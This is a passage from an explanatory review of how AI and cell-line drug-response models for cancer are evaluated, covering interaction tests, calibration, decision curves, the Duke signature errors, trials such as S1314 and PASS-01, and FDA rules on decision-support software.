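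In the row for drug A, the two markers look identical, so a study of patients on drug A alone can't distinguish the two kinds, however large it is. This affects many of the impressive figures in the field. *Discovery of predictive biomarkers for cancer therapy through computational approaches* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a review, lists NeST-VNN, a neural network that predicts sensitivity to CDK4/6 inhibitors, the class of drug that includes ribociclib. Breast cancer patients whom it rated sensitive died at 0.29 times the rate of those it rated strongly resistant. On its own, that ratio is equally consistent with marker 1 and marker 2.

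### The interaction test

The interaction test, which Rydzewski and colleagues applied to TARGETS, asks whether one drug's advantage over another differs between the marker groups. For survival, researchers usually work with hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.6 means that patients on one drug die, or get worse, at 60% of the rate of patients on the other. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* gives the version of the formula for survival:

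hazard = h₀ × exp(b₁ × treatment + b₂ × marker + b₃ × treatment × marker)

Treatment and marker are each 0 or 1, and h₀ is the rate for patients with 0 on both. b₂ is the marker's prognostic effect. The hazard ratio between the drugs is exp(b₁) when the marker is 0 and exp(b₁ + b₃) when it is 1, so the second ratio divided by the first is exp(b₃). If b₃ is zero, the marker does not help a doctor judge which drug is relatively better.

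Readers can often approximate the test from published figures. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* (Novacescu, Musta and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing one group's hazard ratio by the other's and deriving the uncertainty from the two confidence intervals. The same method works for a tool that reads pancreatic biopsy slides with AI and recommends chemotherapy based on either gemcitabine or a fluoropyrimidine, the family that includes fluorouracil. *AI-Selected Biomarker Guides First-Line Treatment Selection in Advanced Pancreatic Cancer* (The ASCO Post, 2026) gives the tool's results for 299 patients from two earlier studies.

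The outcome was the time until the next treatment or death. Where the test recommended gemcitabine, the hazard ratio for gemcitabine against a fluoropyrimidine was 0.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.0). Where it recommended a fluoropyrimidine, the hazard ratio was 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1). The second hazard ratio is 2.5 times the first, and the interval for that ratio, about 1.4 to 4.5, excludes 1, which suggests a real interaction between the recommendation and the treatment effect. For overall survival, the evidence is borderline, because the corresponding ratio is about 1.9 with an interval from almost exactly 1.0 to 3.6.

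A larger problem is that doctors chose these patients' treatments instead of assigning them at random. The researchers used propensity weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely for someone with their characteristics. This balances the groups on recorded characteristics. If doctors gave the harsher regimen to patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded that impression, the weighting can't correct for it.

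Randomised trials avoid this problem but are usually too small for the interaction test. Detecting an interaction as large as the drug's overall effect takes roughly four times as many patients. With two equal marker groups, each group's estimate has twice the variance of the whole trial's estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles it again. Researchers can use stored samples from a finished randomised trial. Novacescu and colleagues accept this as strong evidence if the researchers wrote the analysis plan beforehand and a second trial confirms the result. They know of no bladder cancer marker that fully meets the standard for a predictive marker, despite a decade of searching for one that works for immunotherapy.

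#### When prognosis is enough

Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argues that oncologists often don't need a marker that interacts with treatment. For drugs without a specific target, he says, the absolute benefit matters most. Suppose chemotherapy after surgery cuts every patient's risk of relapse by a third. A patient with a 30% risk gains 10 percentage points, while one with a 6% risk gains 2 and may reasonably refuse the side effects. A purely prognostic marker can distinguish these patients, and MammaPrint, a 70-gene test for early breast cancer, helps doctors in this way. Wang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the low-risk patients it identified as able to skip chemotherapy safely were free of disease after five years.

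Cuzick's argument applies to the decision whether to add a treatment. It helps much less in choosing between two drugs of similar toxicity, because a purely prognostic marker leads to the same choice for every patient. Most drug-response models are meant for choosing between drugs.

### A pancreatic cancer model that ranked patients but not drugs

In August 2026, Wei Quan, David Henault and colleagues posted a preprint on medRxiv that shows how wide the gap between predicting response and choosing a treatment can be. Their model, MULTIPL, combines clinical records, biopsy slides, DNA sequences and gene activity. They trained it on 268 patients from COMPASS, a study in which doctors chose the treatment. They tested it on PASS-01, a trial that randomly assigned 160 people with metastatic pancreatic cancer to one of two standard regimens: modified FOLFIRINOX, a combination built on fluorouracil,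 irinotecan and oxaliplatin, or gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel.

MULTIPL predicted which patients were likely to die sooner. According to Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (2026), patients MULTIPL rated high-risk died at 1.62 times the rate of the others. Its concordance index was 0.595, the highest of any marker tested, meaning that in roughly 60% of pairs of patients, the one with the worse forecast died first. An earlier report on the same trial, *External validation of a multimodal machine learning system to predict outcomes* (Quan, Henault and colleagues, 2025), gave an AUROC of 0.733 for predicting disease control (a tumour that shrank or stayed stable). Gene activity alone reached 0.709, so the other data added little.

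In the August study's main test, no marker predicted which regimen would hold off the cancer for longer. One result seems to contradict this. Among patients for whom MULTIPL recommended gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, those who received it died at 0.47 times the rate of those on FOLFIRINOX (interval 0.28 to 0.82). Among patients for whom MULTIPL recommended FOLFIRINOX, survival did not differ between the two regimens.

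The overall trial result explains much of this. In *PASS-01* (2025), the trial's main report, patients on FOLFIRINOX died at 1.57 times the rate of those on gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, a hazard ratio of 0.64 in favour of that combination. Since 0.64 lies well inside the interval from 0.28 to 0.82, a random group of patients could have produced a similar figure. An oncologist who followed MULTIPL would also have done no better than one who gave everybody gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, because the patients for whom it recommended FOLFIRINOX gained nothing from that treatment.

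With 160 patients, PASS-01 could have detected only a very large interaction, so the trial may have missed a weaker ability of MULTIPL to match patients to drugs. MULTIPL was trained on patient data, so negative results like this one are not limited to models trained on cell lines.

#### A model that includes cell lines

The company Concr took the same test with FarrSight, which was trained on data from 190,005 patients, 890 cell lines and 335 xenografts, according to *Multi-modal digital twin model outperforms conventional biomarker stratification in pancreatic cancer*. Concr made its predictions without seeing the outcomes, and researchers in Toronto scored them. *Independent test shows Concr’s 'digital twins' predict whether chemotherapy will control* (2026), a release from Cambridge Enterprise, an investor in Concr, reports an AUROC of 0.74, almost the same as MULTIPL's, for disease control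 in the 115 patients whom the researchers could assess.

The release also reports that patients who happened to receive the regimen FarrSight favoured had a 26% lower risk of death, and calls this an early sign that the platform could help choose between treatments. It gives no confidence interval. If the estimate is about as precise as the trial's own comparison, scaled to 115 patients, the interval around the hazard ratio of 0.74 runs from roughly 0.48 to 1.15, which is compatible with no effect. A rule that favoured gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel for every patient would have shown a 36% lower risk in the full trial. The two figures come from different sets of patients, but a useful test would compare FarrSight with that rule.

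### What a fairly accurate model means for one patient

Suppose a model flags 70% of the patients who would respond to a drug (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves unflagged 70% of those who would not (its specificity). If its scores follow bell curves, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, close to PERCEPTION's result in breast cancer. Among 100 patients, the outcome depends on how many respond to the drug in the first place:

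| | 20 of 100 respond | 10 of 100 respond |
|---|---|---|
| Responders whom the model flags | 14 | 7 |
| Non-responders whom the model flags | 24 | 27 |
| Flagged patients who respond | 14 of 38 (37%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Unflagged patients who respond | 6 of 62 (10%) | 3 of 66 (5%) |

Most flagged patients do not respond in either case, although they are about twice as likely to respond as patients overall. Whether using the model helps depends on how well the alternative drug works. Suppose the alternative works in 30% of patients, whatever their model score, so giving it to all 100 patients yields 30 responses. If the first drug has a 20% response rate, doctors who give it to the 38 flagged patients and the alternative to the other 62 can expect 14 + 18.6 responses, or about 33. If the first drug has a 10% response rate, following the model yields 7 + 19.8, or about 27, so it would do harm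 compared with giving everyone the alternative.

The calculation changes again if the score is partly prognostic, because flagged patients may also respond better to the alternative. If 45% of them respond to it and 21% of the rest do, the average is still 30%, but flagged patients would do better on the alternative than on the first drug, which helps 37% of them.

A wrong choice also does more harm in some cancers than in others. In PASS-01, only 54% of patients went on to a second treatment, so nearly half received only the first one chosen. In testicular cancer, wrongly predicting resistance to cisplatin could deprive a patient of a cure. For someone who has run out of standard options, a 21% chance of response might be worth taking.

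### Calibration

A doctor choosing between two drugs needs calibrated probabilities of response. If a model is calibrated, then about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of response will respond, for example. AUROC does not measure calibration. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged.

Calibration fails easily when response rates differ between the training data and patients. If that is the only difference, the correction is simple:

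patient's odds = predicted odds × (odds of response among patients / odds of response in training)

Suppose half of the training cell lines counted as sensitive to each of two drugs. The model gives a patient a 60% chance of responding to the first drug and a 40% chance for the second. In trials, 10% of patients respond to the first and 40% to the second. Because the training odds are 1, the correction multiplies the model's odds by the odds of response in trials. This gives 1.5 × 1/9 for the first drug, a 14% chance, and 0.67 × 0.67 for the second, a 31% chance, so the model ranked the drugs in the wrong order.

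If the relation between profile and response has changed too, only patients' results can recalibrate the model. Developers usually keep the model's ranking and refit the conversion from scores to probabilities. Even estimating a 20% response rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 patients per drug.

### Uncertainty estimates and abstention

A calibrated model's predictions may still be much more certain for some patients than for others. Developers can estimate the uncertainty of each prediction by training several versions of a model and measuring how much their predictions differ. LEAP's 25 regressions for each drug could be used this way. Another method, conformal prediction, applies the finished model to examples it has not seen, finds the margin that covers, say, 90% of its errors, and puts that margin around each new prediction. For any model, this guarantees that about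 90% of the resulting ranges will contain the true response, provided that new patients come from the same population as those examples.

Abstention means the model gives no prediction when its uncertainty is too high, and the doctor chooses treatment as usual. The remaining predictions should be more accurate, but fewer patients get one, so a fair report gives the accuracy and the share of patients covered. The rule for abstaining must also use only what is known before treatment. The AUROC of 0.75 for PERCEPTION on head and neck cancers doesn't meet this condition, because Sinha and colleagues left out the middle third of measured responses, and a doctor can't know beforehand which patients will fall there.

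### Decision curves

Decision-curve analysis asks whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than simple policies such as treating everyone or no one. It starts from the threshold, which is the lowest chance of response at which a patient would accept the drug. Someone with a good alternative, or a strong fear of side effects, has a high threshold. The net benefit of a policy at threshold t is

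net benefit = (treated responders / all patients) − (treated non-responders / all patients) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor sets the price of treating someone in vain. At a threshold of 20%, it is 0.25, so treating four non-responders cancels out the gain from treating one responder. For the model above and a drug with a 20% response rate, the net benefits are:

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Treat flagged patients | Treat no one |
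|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0 |

The model is useful for thresholds between about 10%, the response rate among unflagged patients, and 37%, the rate among flagged patients. Below that range, treating everyone is better, and above it, treating no one is better. If the overall response rate is 10%, the useful range moves to between 5% and 21%, so a patient with a threshold of 30% would be better off ignoring the model.

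The standard curve counts every response as a benefit of the drug, even in patients who would have responded equally well to another treatment. To choose between two drugs, researchers would need to compare outcomes in patients randomly assigned to each, as in PASS-01.

### Whether these safeguards survive distribution shift

Direct evidence on this question is scarce for drug-response models. Tests on patients mostly report an AUROC or a p-value, and neither shows whether the predicted values are accurate. The nearest evidence comes from moving models between cell-line screens. When Partin and colleagues trained UNO on gCSI and tested it on CTRP, it did worse than always predicting the average. Even for this move, a user would have to recalibrate the model before setting a treatment threshold.

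The most favourable report comes from Concr, whose co-founder Matthew Griffiths says that the probabilities FarrSight gave in PASS-01 "were in line with what actually happened". The release supports this only indirectly. Disease control was 76% among patients predicted to achieve it and 48% among the rest, which shows that the two groups differed, but assessing calibration would also require the predicted percentages. FarrSight was also trained on data from a great many patients, so the result is weak evidence of how a model trained only on cell lines would perform.

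Conformal margins fitted on cell lines lose their coverage guarantee in patients, because patients are a different population. A model could instead abstain on unfamiliar profiles, but Jimenez Cortes and colleagues measured patients' tumours as about 30 times further from their training cell lines than CCLE's lines were. On that measure, the model would abstain on nearly every patient. Alignment methods such as ComBat would shrink the distance, so the model would abstain less often even if its predictions were no more accurate.

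Some errors would trigger no warning. In the melanoma experiments by Straussman and colleagues, HGF from neighbouring fibroblasts protected cancer cells that were sensitive to the drug when grown alone. If a model does not take HGF as an input, the profile of a patient whose tumour is protected this way can resemble the training data, and every version of the model may confidently predict that the drug will work.

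## What trials have shown about treatment guided by predictions or laboratory tests

Trials in which predictions guide treatment can show whether a model's errors harm patients more than its correct predictions help them. Researchers at Duke University started such trials with cell-line models in 2007, but the models were built on badly mishandled data. Since then, one randomised trial has tested a cell-line model prospectively, with mostly negative results, and a drug company has used a different one to select patients for a drug. No completed trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to either treatment chosen with a cell-line model or treatment chosen as usual. Randomised trials have tested treatment guided by tumour boards and by drug tests on patients' own cells, but the evidence is modest or conflicting.

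### The Duke signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a seemingly simple method for predicting which patients would respond to a drug. They took the NCI-60 cell lines that were most sensitive and most resistant to the drug, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes as a "signature" to classify patients. They reported success with seven chemotherapy drugs, and later papers added cisplatin, pemetrexed and temozolomide. One paper suggested that the predictions could have raised the response rate in a breast cancer trial from 44% to 70%. Duke then began using a signature to assign lung cancer patients to pemetrexed or cisplatin, each combined with gemcitabine.

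Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas also wanted to use the method, so two statisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, tried to reproduce it. The Duke team had described its steps so poorly that the two had to work out from the posted numbers which cell lines and genes it had used. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) reports simple clerical errors throughout the Duke work.

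The training data for doxorubicin wrongly listed the cell line NCI/ADR-RES as sensitive. "ADR-RES" stands for "adriamycin resistant", and Adriamycin is a brand name for doxorubicin. The labels for pemetrexed were also reversed. A signature trained on reversed labels selects a drug for the patients least likely to benefit from it.

The test data also contained errors. The team had reported testing the doxorubicin signature on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, but only 84 of them were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The journal published a correction, but the new list still contained 15 duplicates, and six samples were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

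The list of cisplatin genes was off by one row. When Baggerly and Coombes plotted the activity of the published genes, sensitive and resistant cell lines looked alike. When they moved down one row, the two groups separated cleanly and 41 of the 45 genes matched. The other four were DNA-repair genes that the Duke team had cited as a sign that the signature made biological sense. The software had selected none of them, and two of the four measurements were not in the dataset.

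The team used three formulas for drug combinations, none of them standard. One added the probabilities of response to four drugs and subtracted their product. If each drug has a 50% chance of working, this gives 2 − 0.06 = 1.94, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The standard formula for independent drugs gives 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94. The team rescaled its results to fit between 0 and 1.

The best result, an AUROC of 0.943, was for cyclophosphamide, a drug that has no effect on cells in a dish because the body must first convert it into its active form. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they tried to reproduce it. The original team had built this signature from the same cell lines it used for pemetrexed. The main figure in the temozolomide paper was a copy of the one for cisplatin.

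Duke paused its trials in 2009, restarted them after an internal review, and closed them permanently in 2010. Journals retracted the 2006 paper and several that followed. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct, and by then the affair had led to new rules for tests of this kind. The Duke trials never tested a sound cell-line model, so they provide little evidence about whether one would help patients. But the method had appeared to pass several tests on independent groups of patients, which is a reason to be cautious about retrospective results that nobody outside the original team has reproduced.

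### A cell-line score in a randomised bladder cancer trial

The best prospective test of a cell-line model is S1314, a trial run by SWOG, a cancer trials network funded by the US National Cancer Institute. It tested COXEN (coexpression extrapolation), which starts with genes whose activity tracked drug response in the NCI-60 panel, then keeps only those that behaved similarly in patients' tumours. The second step addresses the differences between cell lines and tumours by discarding genes, whereas ComBat adjusts the data. The test was demanding because S1314 enrolled patients with bladder cancer, which the NCI-60 panel does not include.

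The trial enrolled 237 people between 2014 and 2017 whose cancer had grown into the bladder's muscle. Before surgery to remove the bladder, patients were randomly assigned to chemotherapy with either gemcitabine and cisplatin or dose-dense MVAC, which combines methotrexate, vinblastine, doxorubicin and cisplatin. The researchers had fixed a score and a cutoff for each regimen in advance. The scores did not influence treatment, so the trial could show whether they predicted response but not whether choosing treatment by them helps patients.

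The main outcome was whether the surgeons found any cancer left. Complete responses among the 167 patients whom the researchers could assess were as follows, with odds ratios adjusted for the stage of the cancer and the patients' fitness:

| Regimen and its score | Favourable score | Unfavourable score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemcitabine with cisplatin | 8 of 18 (44%) | 20 of 64 (31%) | 2.63 (0.82 to 8.36) |
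| Dose-dense MVAC | 10 of 30 (33%) | 17 of 55 (31%) | 1.12 (0.42 to 2.95) |

In S1314, neither COXEN score significantly predicted response. In an earlier group of patients treated with MVAC, COXEN had correctly identified 83% of responders and 64% of non-responders. In S1314, the MVAC score correctly identified 37% of responders and 63% of non-responders, the rates expected from picking 37% of patients at random as likely responders.

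The researchers also tested whether either score could help choose between the regimens and found no sign that it could (p-values for the interaction between score and regimen ranged from 0.43 to 0.88). The trial was too small to rule out a modest interaction. They had planned it to detect a 30-point difference in response rates, much larger than the 13 points they saw for gemcitabine with cisplatin.

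One result was positive when the researchers combined the two groups, as the protocol allowed. The cancer had shrunk to a superficial stage or disappeared in 65% of patients with a favourable gemcitabine–cisplatin score and 48% of the rest (p = 0.02). A follow-up, *Long term outcomes from a phase 2 study of neoadjuvant chemotherapy*, found that a favourable score was also associated with longer overall survival in the combined groups (hazard ratio 0.45, interval 0.20 to 0.99), but not significantly within either one. SWOG's *Biomarker for Bladder Cancer Survival* (2022) calls the trial the first of its kind in these patients.

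The investigators took this as support for building predictive markers from cell lines. A more cautious reading is that the score forecasts who does well on either regimen. Both regimens contain cisplatin, so S1314 can't show whether the score detects sensitivity to that drug or bladder cancers with a better outlook whatever the treatment.

The laboratory measurement was also inconsistent. The researchers tested samples from seven patients twice, with two scores per patient. In four of the 14 pairs of results, the score was favourable in one run and unfavourable in the other. If that rate held in routine use, more than a quarter of scores could switch between favourable and unfavourable on a repeat test, however good the model was.

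### Choosing patients for a drug by their score

Allarity Therapeutics, a drug company, uses a cell-line model to decide who may enter its trials. Its Drug Response Predictor (DRP) for stenoparib, a drug that impairs DNA repair, uses 414 genes, according to a company conference poster (Allarity Therapeutics, 2026). According to *First-in-human study of the PARP/tankyrase inhibitor E7449*, which uses the drug's earlier name, the developers measured the IC50 in 74 cell lines, 61 of which had matching gene-activity data. They kept genes whose activity had a correlation with the IC50 above 0.25 or below −0.25. The paper defines a patient's score as the difference between the average activity of the 172 "sensitivity" genes and that of the 242 "resistance" genes.

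The cutoff is loose enough that, with 61 cell lines, about one in 20 genes unrelated to the drug would pass it by chance, and a laboratory measures many thousands of genes. Averaging over hundreds of genes reduces the effect of these unrelated genes but doesn't remove it.

The phase 2 trial of stenoparib in advanced ovarian cancer admitted only patients with a score above 50 (Targeted Oncology, 2025). Among the 15 who took the drug twice a day, more than half were still alive after a median follow-up of 21.8 months, and two had stayed on treatment for over two years (OncLive, 2025). These figures are encouraging for a cancer that had stopped responding to platinum drugs, but the trial had no comparison group and no patients with low scores. The survival times could therefore reflect the drug, the selection of relatively fit patients, or selection by score. If patients with low scores would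 have done equally well, the test only excluded people who could have benefited from the drug.

Allarity's other evidence leaves the same gap. *Predicting efficacy of epirubicin by a multigene assay in advanced breast cancer* applied a predictor to stored tumours from 140 patients and found that those with higher scores went longer before their cancer grew. All 140 had taken epirubicin, so the score could be prognostic, meaning that it predicts how patients fare whichever drug they take. The National Cancer Institute lists a newer study, *Clinical Pre-screening Protocol for Ovarian Cancer*, as active. It collects stored tumour tissue to see which of Allarity's drugs might suit a patient later.

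### Newer programs have not yet guided treatment

In December 2026, Healthcare Today's *UCL researchers develop tool for aggressive blood cancers* described a program for triple-negative breast cancer, a fast-growing type that lacks the usual drug targets. (The headline names the wrong disease.) Jasmin Fisher's group at University College London (UCL) used symbolic AI, which follows explicit logical rules that people can inspect. They built computer models of the tumours of 31 patients from PARTNER, a trial of chemotherapy with or without the drug olaparib, then simulated the treatments.

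The simulations correctly predicted whether treatment would work in 23 of 31 patients (74%). Eighteen patients responded fully, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 58% of the time. With so few patients, the confidence interval around 74% runs from about 57% to 86%, so the simulations' advantage over that simple rule could be due to chance.

The program also suggested an extra drug for 12 of the 13 patients who had not responded fully, and predicted that 10 of them would then have had no invasive cancer left. Nobody can check those predictions, because the patients never received the drugs. Fisher describes the program as an aid to clinicians, who might reject its suggestions as too toxic.

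Concr's FarrSight model did well at predicting disease control in the PASS-01 pancreatic cancer trial, but no trial has compared the outcomes of patients whose clinicians use the model with those of patients whose clinicians don't. Concr's co-founder Uzma Asghar, an oncologist, told The Hospitalist that this comparison would be the last step before wide use.

### Tumour boards

Molecular tumour boards are the closest existing alternative because they also match drugs to a tumour's molecular profile. A June 2026 meta-analysis pooled 78 studies of these boards, with 9,195 patients. About half of the patients received the treatment a board had recommended.

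| Outcome | Randomised trials | Retrospective studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio for death | 0.87 (0.76 to 1.01) | 0.62 |
| Hazard ratio for progression | 0.73 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.63 |
| Chance of tumour response, relative to other treatment | 1.75 (1.24 to 2.47) | 3.32 |

In the randomised trials, patients on the recommended treatment went longer before their cancer progressed, and their tumours shrank more often. It is less certain that they lived longer. The best estimate is a 13% lower risk of death, but the interval around it just includes no effect.

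In the retrospective studies, the estimated reduction in the risk of death was 38%, about three times as large. The researchers rated the risk of bias as serious in most of the non-randomised studies. One likely cause is that patients have to stay well enough to get a biopsy, wait for the board's advice and start the drug. Those who do would probably outlive the others on any treatment. A retrospective study of a drug-response model would face the same bias, so a model that appeared to cut deaths by a third might have a much smaller effect.

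Even the randomised figures may not measure how well boards match drugs to tumours. A board often gives patients access to newer drugs that the comparison group can't get, and some of the benefit may come from those drugs rather than from the matching.

### Drug tests on patients' own cells

Many studies that test drugs on patients' own cells do not change anyone's treatment. *Chemotherapy sensitivity score based on ex vivo 3D tumour testing* describes a study of 89 ovarian cancer patients in which Dutch researchers exposed tumour clusters to several drugs and built a score by correlating the results with patients' responses to carboplatin and paclitaxel. A score fitted this way needs testing in new patients to establish its accuracy. UCSF's *Can Mini Organs Help Predict Breast Tumors’ Response to Therapy?* (2026) describes organoids grown from breast tumours, which researchers used to check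 findings from I-SPY2, a large breast cancer trial.

The EXALT studies at the Medical University of Vienna used laboratory drug tests to guide treatment. Researchers put drugs on blood or tissue samples from patients with advanced blood cancers, then used automated microscopes to count how many cancerous and healthy cells died. Counting the healthy cells addresses part of the toxicity problem that IC50 rankings ignore. In EXALT-1, the team tested samples from 143 patients and treated 56 of them according to the results. For 30 of the 56 (54%), the cancer stayed under control at least 1.3 times as long as on their previous treatment.

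#### Why comparing a patient with their own past is weak evidence

EXALT-1 used the progression-free survival ratio, which divides the time before the cancer grows on the new treatment by the time on the previous one. Researchers like it because each patient serves as their own control and nobody has to receive the standard treatment. They usually count a ratio of 1.3 or more as a benefit, reasoning that cancers tend to resist each successive treatment sooner.

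Luck alone produces many such ratios, though. Suppose that a patient's risk of progression is constant over time on each treatment and that the two times are independent. The chance of a ratio of at least 1.3 is then

1 / (1 + 1.3k)

where k is the rate of progression on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. If the treatments are equally good, k is 1 and 43% of patients pass. If patients progress one and a half times as fast on the new treatment, 34% still pass. The tumour-board meta-analysis found that between 33% and 43% of patients had a ratio of at least 1.3, which is almost exactly this range.

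The 54% in EXALT-1 is higher than 43%, but with 56 patients the interval of about 41% to 66% includes 43%. In practice, a patient's times on successive treatments are probably correlated, because some cancers grow slowly throughout, and this would reduce the share who pass by luck. The result is therefore a reasonable sign that the test helped, but not of how much.

Patient selection also biases the measure, because people join these studies after their last treatment failed, sometimes very quickly. A patient whose cancer progressed after one month on that treatment needs only about six weeks without progression on the new one to count as a success, while a patient whose cancer progressed after a year needs nearly 16 months. The earlier time also usually comes from medical records, where scans may have been less regular than in the study.

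#### Randomised results

Two randomised trials of laboratory tests for choosing chemotherapy had different results. In a British trial published in 2007, 180 women with ovarian cancer that resisted platinum drugs received chemotherapy either based on a test of their tumour cells or chosen by their doctor. The cancer stayed under control for a median of 104 days with the test and 93 days without it. The hazard ratio was 0.8 (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.10), and survival did not differ.

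The second trial, published in 2023, used ChemoID, a test that measures how well chemotherapy drugs kill a tumour's stem-like cells as well as the bulk of the tumour. Among patients with recurrent glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, median survival was 12.5 months when the test guided the choice of drugs and 9 months when doctors chose. The hazard ratio for death was 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.81. These results come from an interim analysis of a small trial. Such analyses tend to exaggerate benefits because small trials reach significance mainly when chance inflates the effect, so a larger trial would probably find a smaller benefit.

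The Vienna group designed EXALT-2 to answer the question for blood cancers. The trial randomly assigns patients to treatment based on the cell test, DNA results or the doctor's judgement, so it compares the two tests with each other and with usual care.

### AI markers tested within randomised trials

The most convincing example of an AI model trained on patients' data comes from prostate cancer. The company Artera trained a model on digitised biopsy slides and clinical records from several trials, then applied it unchanged to 1,594 men from another trial. That trial had randomly assigned half of the men to radiotherapy alone and half to radiotherapy with four months of hormone therapy.

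The model flagged about a third of the men. Among them, hormone therapy cut the rate at which the cancer spread to distant organs to about a third (hazard ratio 0.34, interval 0.19 to 0.63). Among the others, it made little difference (0.92, interval 0.59 to 1.43). The interaction test gave p = 0.01, so the model appears to identify who benefits from the treatment, which MULTIPL failed to do in pancreatic cancer. The developers trained the model on patients from randomised trials, which, unlike cell-line screens, let them compare how each kind of tumour fared with and without the treatment.

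The ASCO Post's *AI biomarker may guide adjuvant chemotherapy in resected pancreatic cancer* describes a smaller test, in which researchers applied a marker to 313 patients from PRODIGE-24, a randomised trial of chemotherapy after surgery for pancreatic cancer. Of these patients, 137 had received gemcitabine and 176 modified FOLFIRINOX. In the gemcitabine group, patients with an unfavourable prediction relapsed or died at 1.69 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.04 to 2.73). A marker that predicts outcome regardless of the drug could produce that result, so the researchers also tested for an interaction, meaning a difference in the marker's hazard ratio between the two drugs. With an interval that wide in one group and a similar one in the other, such a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the two hazard ratios differed by a factor of about 2.7 or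 more.

### What each trial design can show

These trials differ in what chance decides, and therefore in what they can prove.

| Design | How it works | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker-selected group | Everyone with a high score gets the drug | How high-scoring patients fare on the drug | Stenoparib in ovarian cancer |
| Marker measured, treatment randomised | Patients receive one of two treatments at random, whatever their score | Whether the score helps to choose between the treatments | S1314, PASS-01 |
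| Marker strategy | Chance decides whether the test guides the patient's treatment | Whether patients do better when doctors use the test | The ovarian and ChemoID trials |
| Randomised disagreement | Chance decides between the model's choice and the doctor's, only where they differ | Whether the model's choices are better than the doctor's | None of the trials above |

A marker-strategy trial addresses the clinician's question most directly, but it can mislead when the test simply sends more patients to the drug that works better on average. In PASS-01, patients lived longer on gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel than on the other regimen. A model that recommended the first regimen to everyone, without distinguishing between patients, would therefore appear better than doctors who split their patients between the two. To guard against this, researchers can add a group whose members receive the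 drugs at random, in the same proportions as the model recommends them.

Marker-strategy trials also need many patients, because the test often recommends what the doctor would have chosen anyway. For response rates p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level takes roughly

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The model in the earlier example flags 70% of responders and 30% of non-responders to a drug that works in 20% of patients, while the alternative works in 30%. Following the model's predictions raises the expected number of responses per 100 patients to 32.6, from 30 if everyone received the alternative. A trial would need about 10,000 patients, 5,000 per group, to detect this difference, but S1314 enrolled 237 and PASS-01 enrolled 160.

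Randomising only the patients for whom the model and the doctor disagree is more efficient. If the doctor would otherwise give everyone the alternative, they disagree on the 38 in every 100 patients whom the model flags. These patients have a 37% response rate on the model's choice and 30% on the alternative. The trial would then need to randomise about 1,500 patients and test about 3,900 to find them.

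Improving the model would reduce the number of patients the trial needs far more than improving the trial's design. If the model correctly identified 85% of responders and 85% of non-responders, treatment guided by it would produce about 38 responses per 100 patients, and an ordinary marker-strategy trial would need about 1,000 patients. No model trained only on cell lines has come close to that accuracy in a fair test on patients.

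Trials that measure survival depend on the number of deaths instead. With equal groups and the same chance of success, a trial needs about 31.4 / (ln HR)² events, where HR is the hazard ratio. Confirming the hazard ratio of 0.87 for death seen in the tumour-board trials would take about 1,600 deaths. Confirming the 0.73 for progression would take only about 320 progressions, which is one reason trials of personalised treatment so often report progression and leave survival uncertain.

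## What regulators and clinical guidelines require

Showing that a model with modest performance helps patients could take a trial with thousands of participants, but in most cases the law doesn't require one. Regulators in the United States and Europe mainly want evidence of clinical validity, meaning that a test's result tracks patients' outcomes. It is mostly guideline panels, insurers and scientific bodies that ask for evidence of clinical utility, meaning that using the test improves those outcomes.

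In September 2026, an FDA advisory panel voted in favour of approving Galleri, a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers at once. According to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026), the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision. Similarly, according to the preamble to the European Union's regulation on diagnostic tests, a test's benefit lies in the accurate information it gives, and the patient's outcome also depends on the treatments available.

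### When software that suggests a cancer drug is a medical device

US law exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's oversight. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions. To be exempt, the software has to meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from a laboratory test, or patterns such as a genetic sequence.
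- It works with ordinary medical information about the patient, or with sources such as published trials and guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Several of the agency's examples come from cancer care. A program is exempt if a doctor types in the result of an authorised EGFR test and gets back the approved lung cancer drugs that go with that test. Software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by their results in clinical studies can also be exempt, if doctors can read the full study reports and see how the software ranked the drugs. But software that reads a file of a tumour's DNA variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs is a medical device, because the file counts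 as a pattern.

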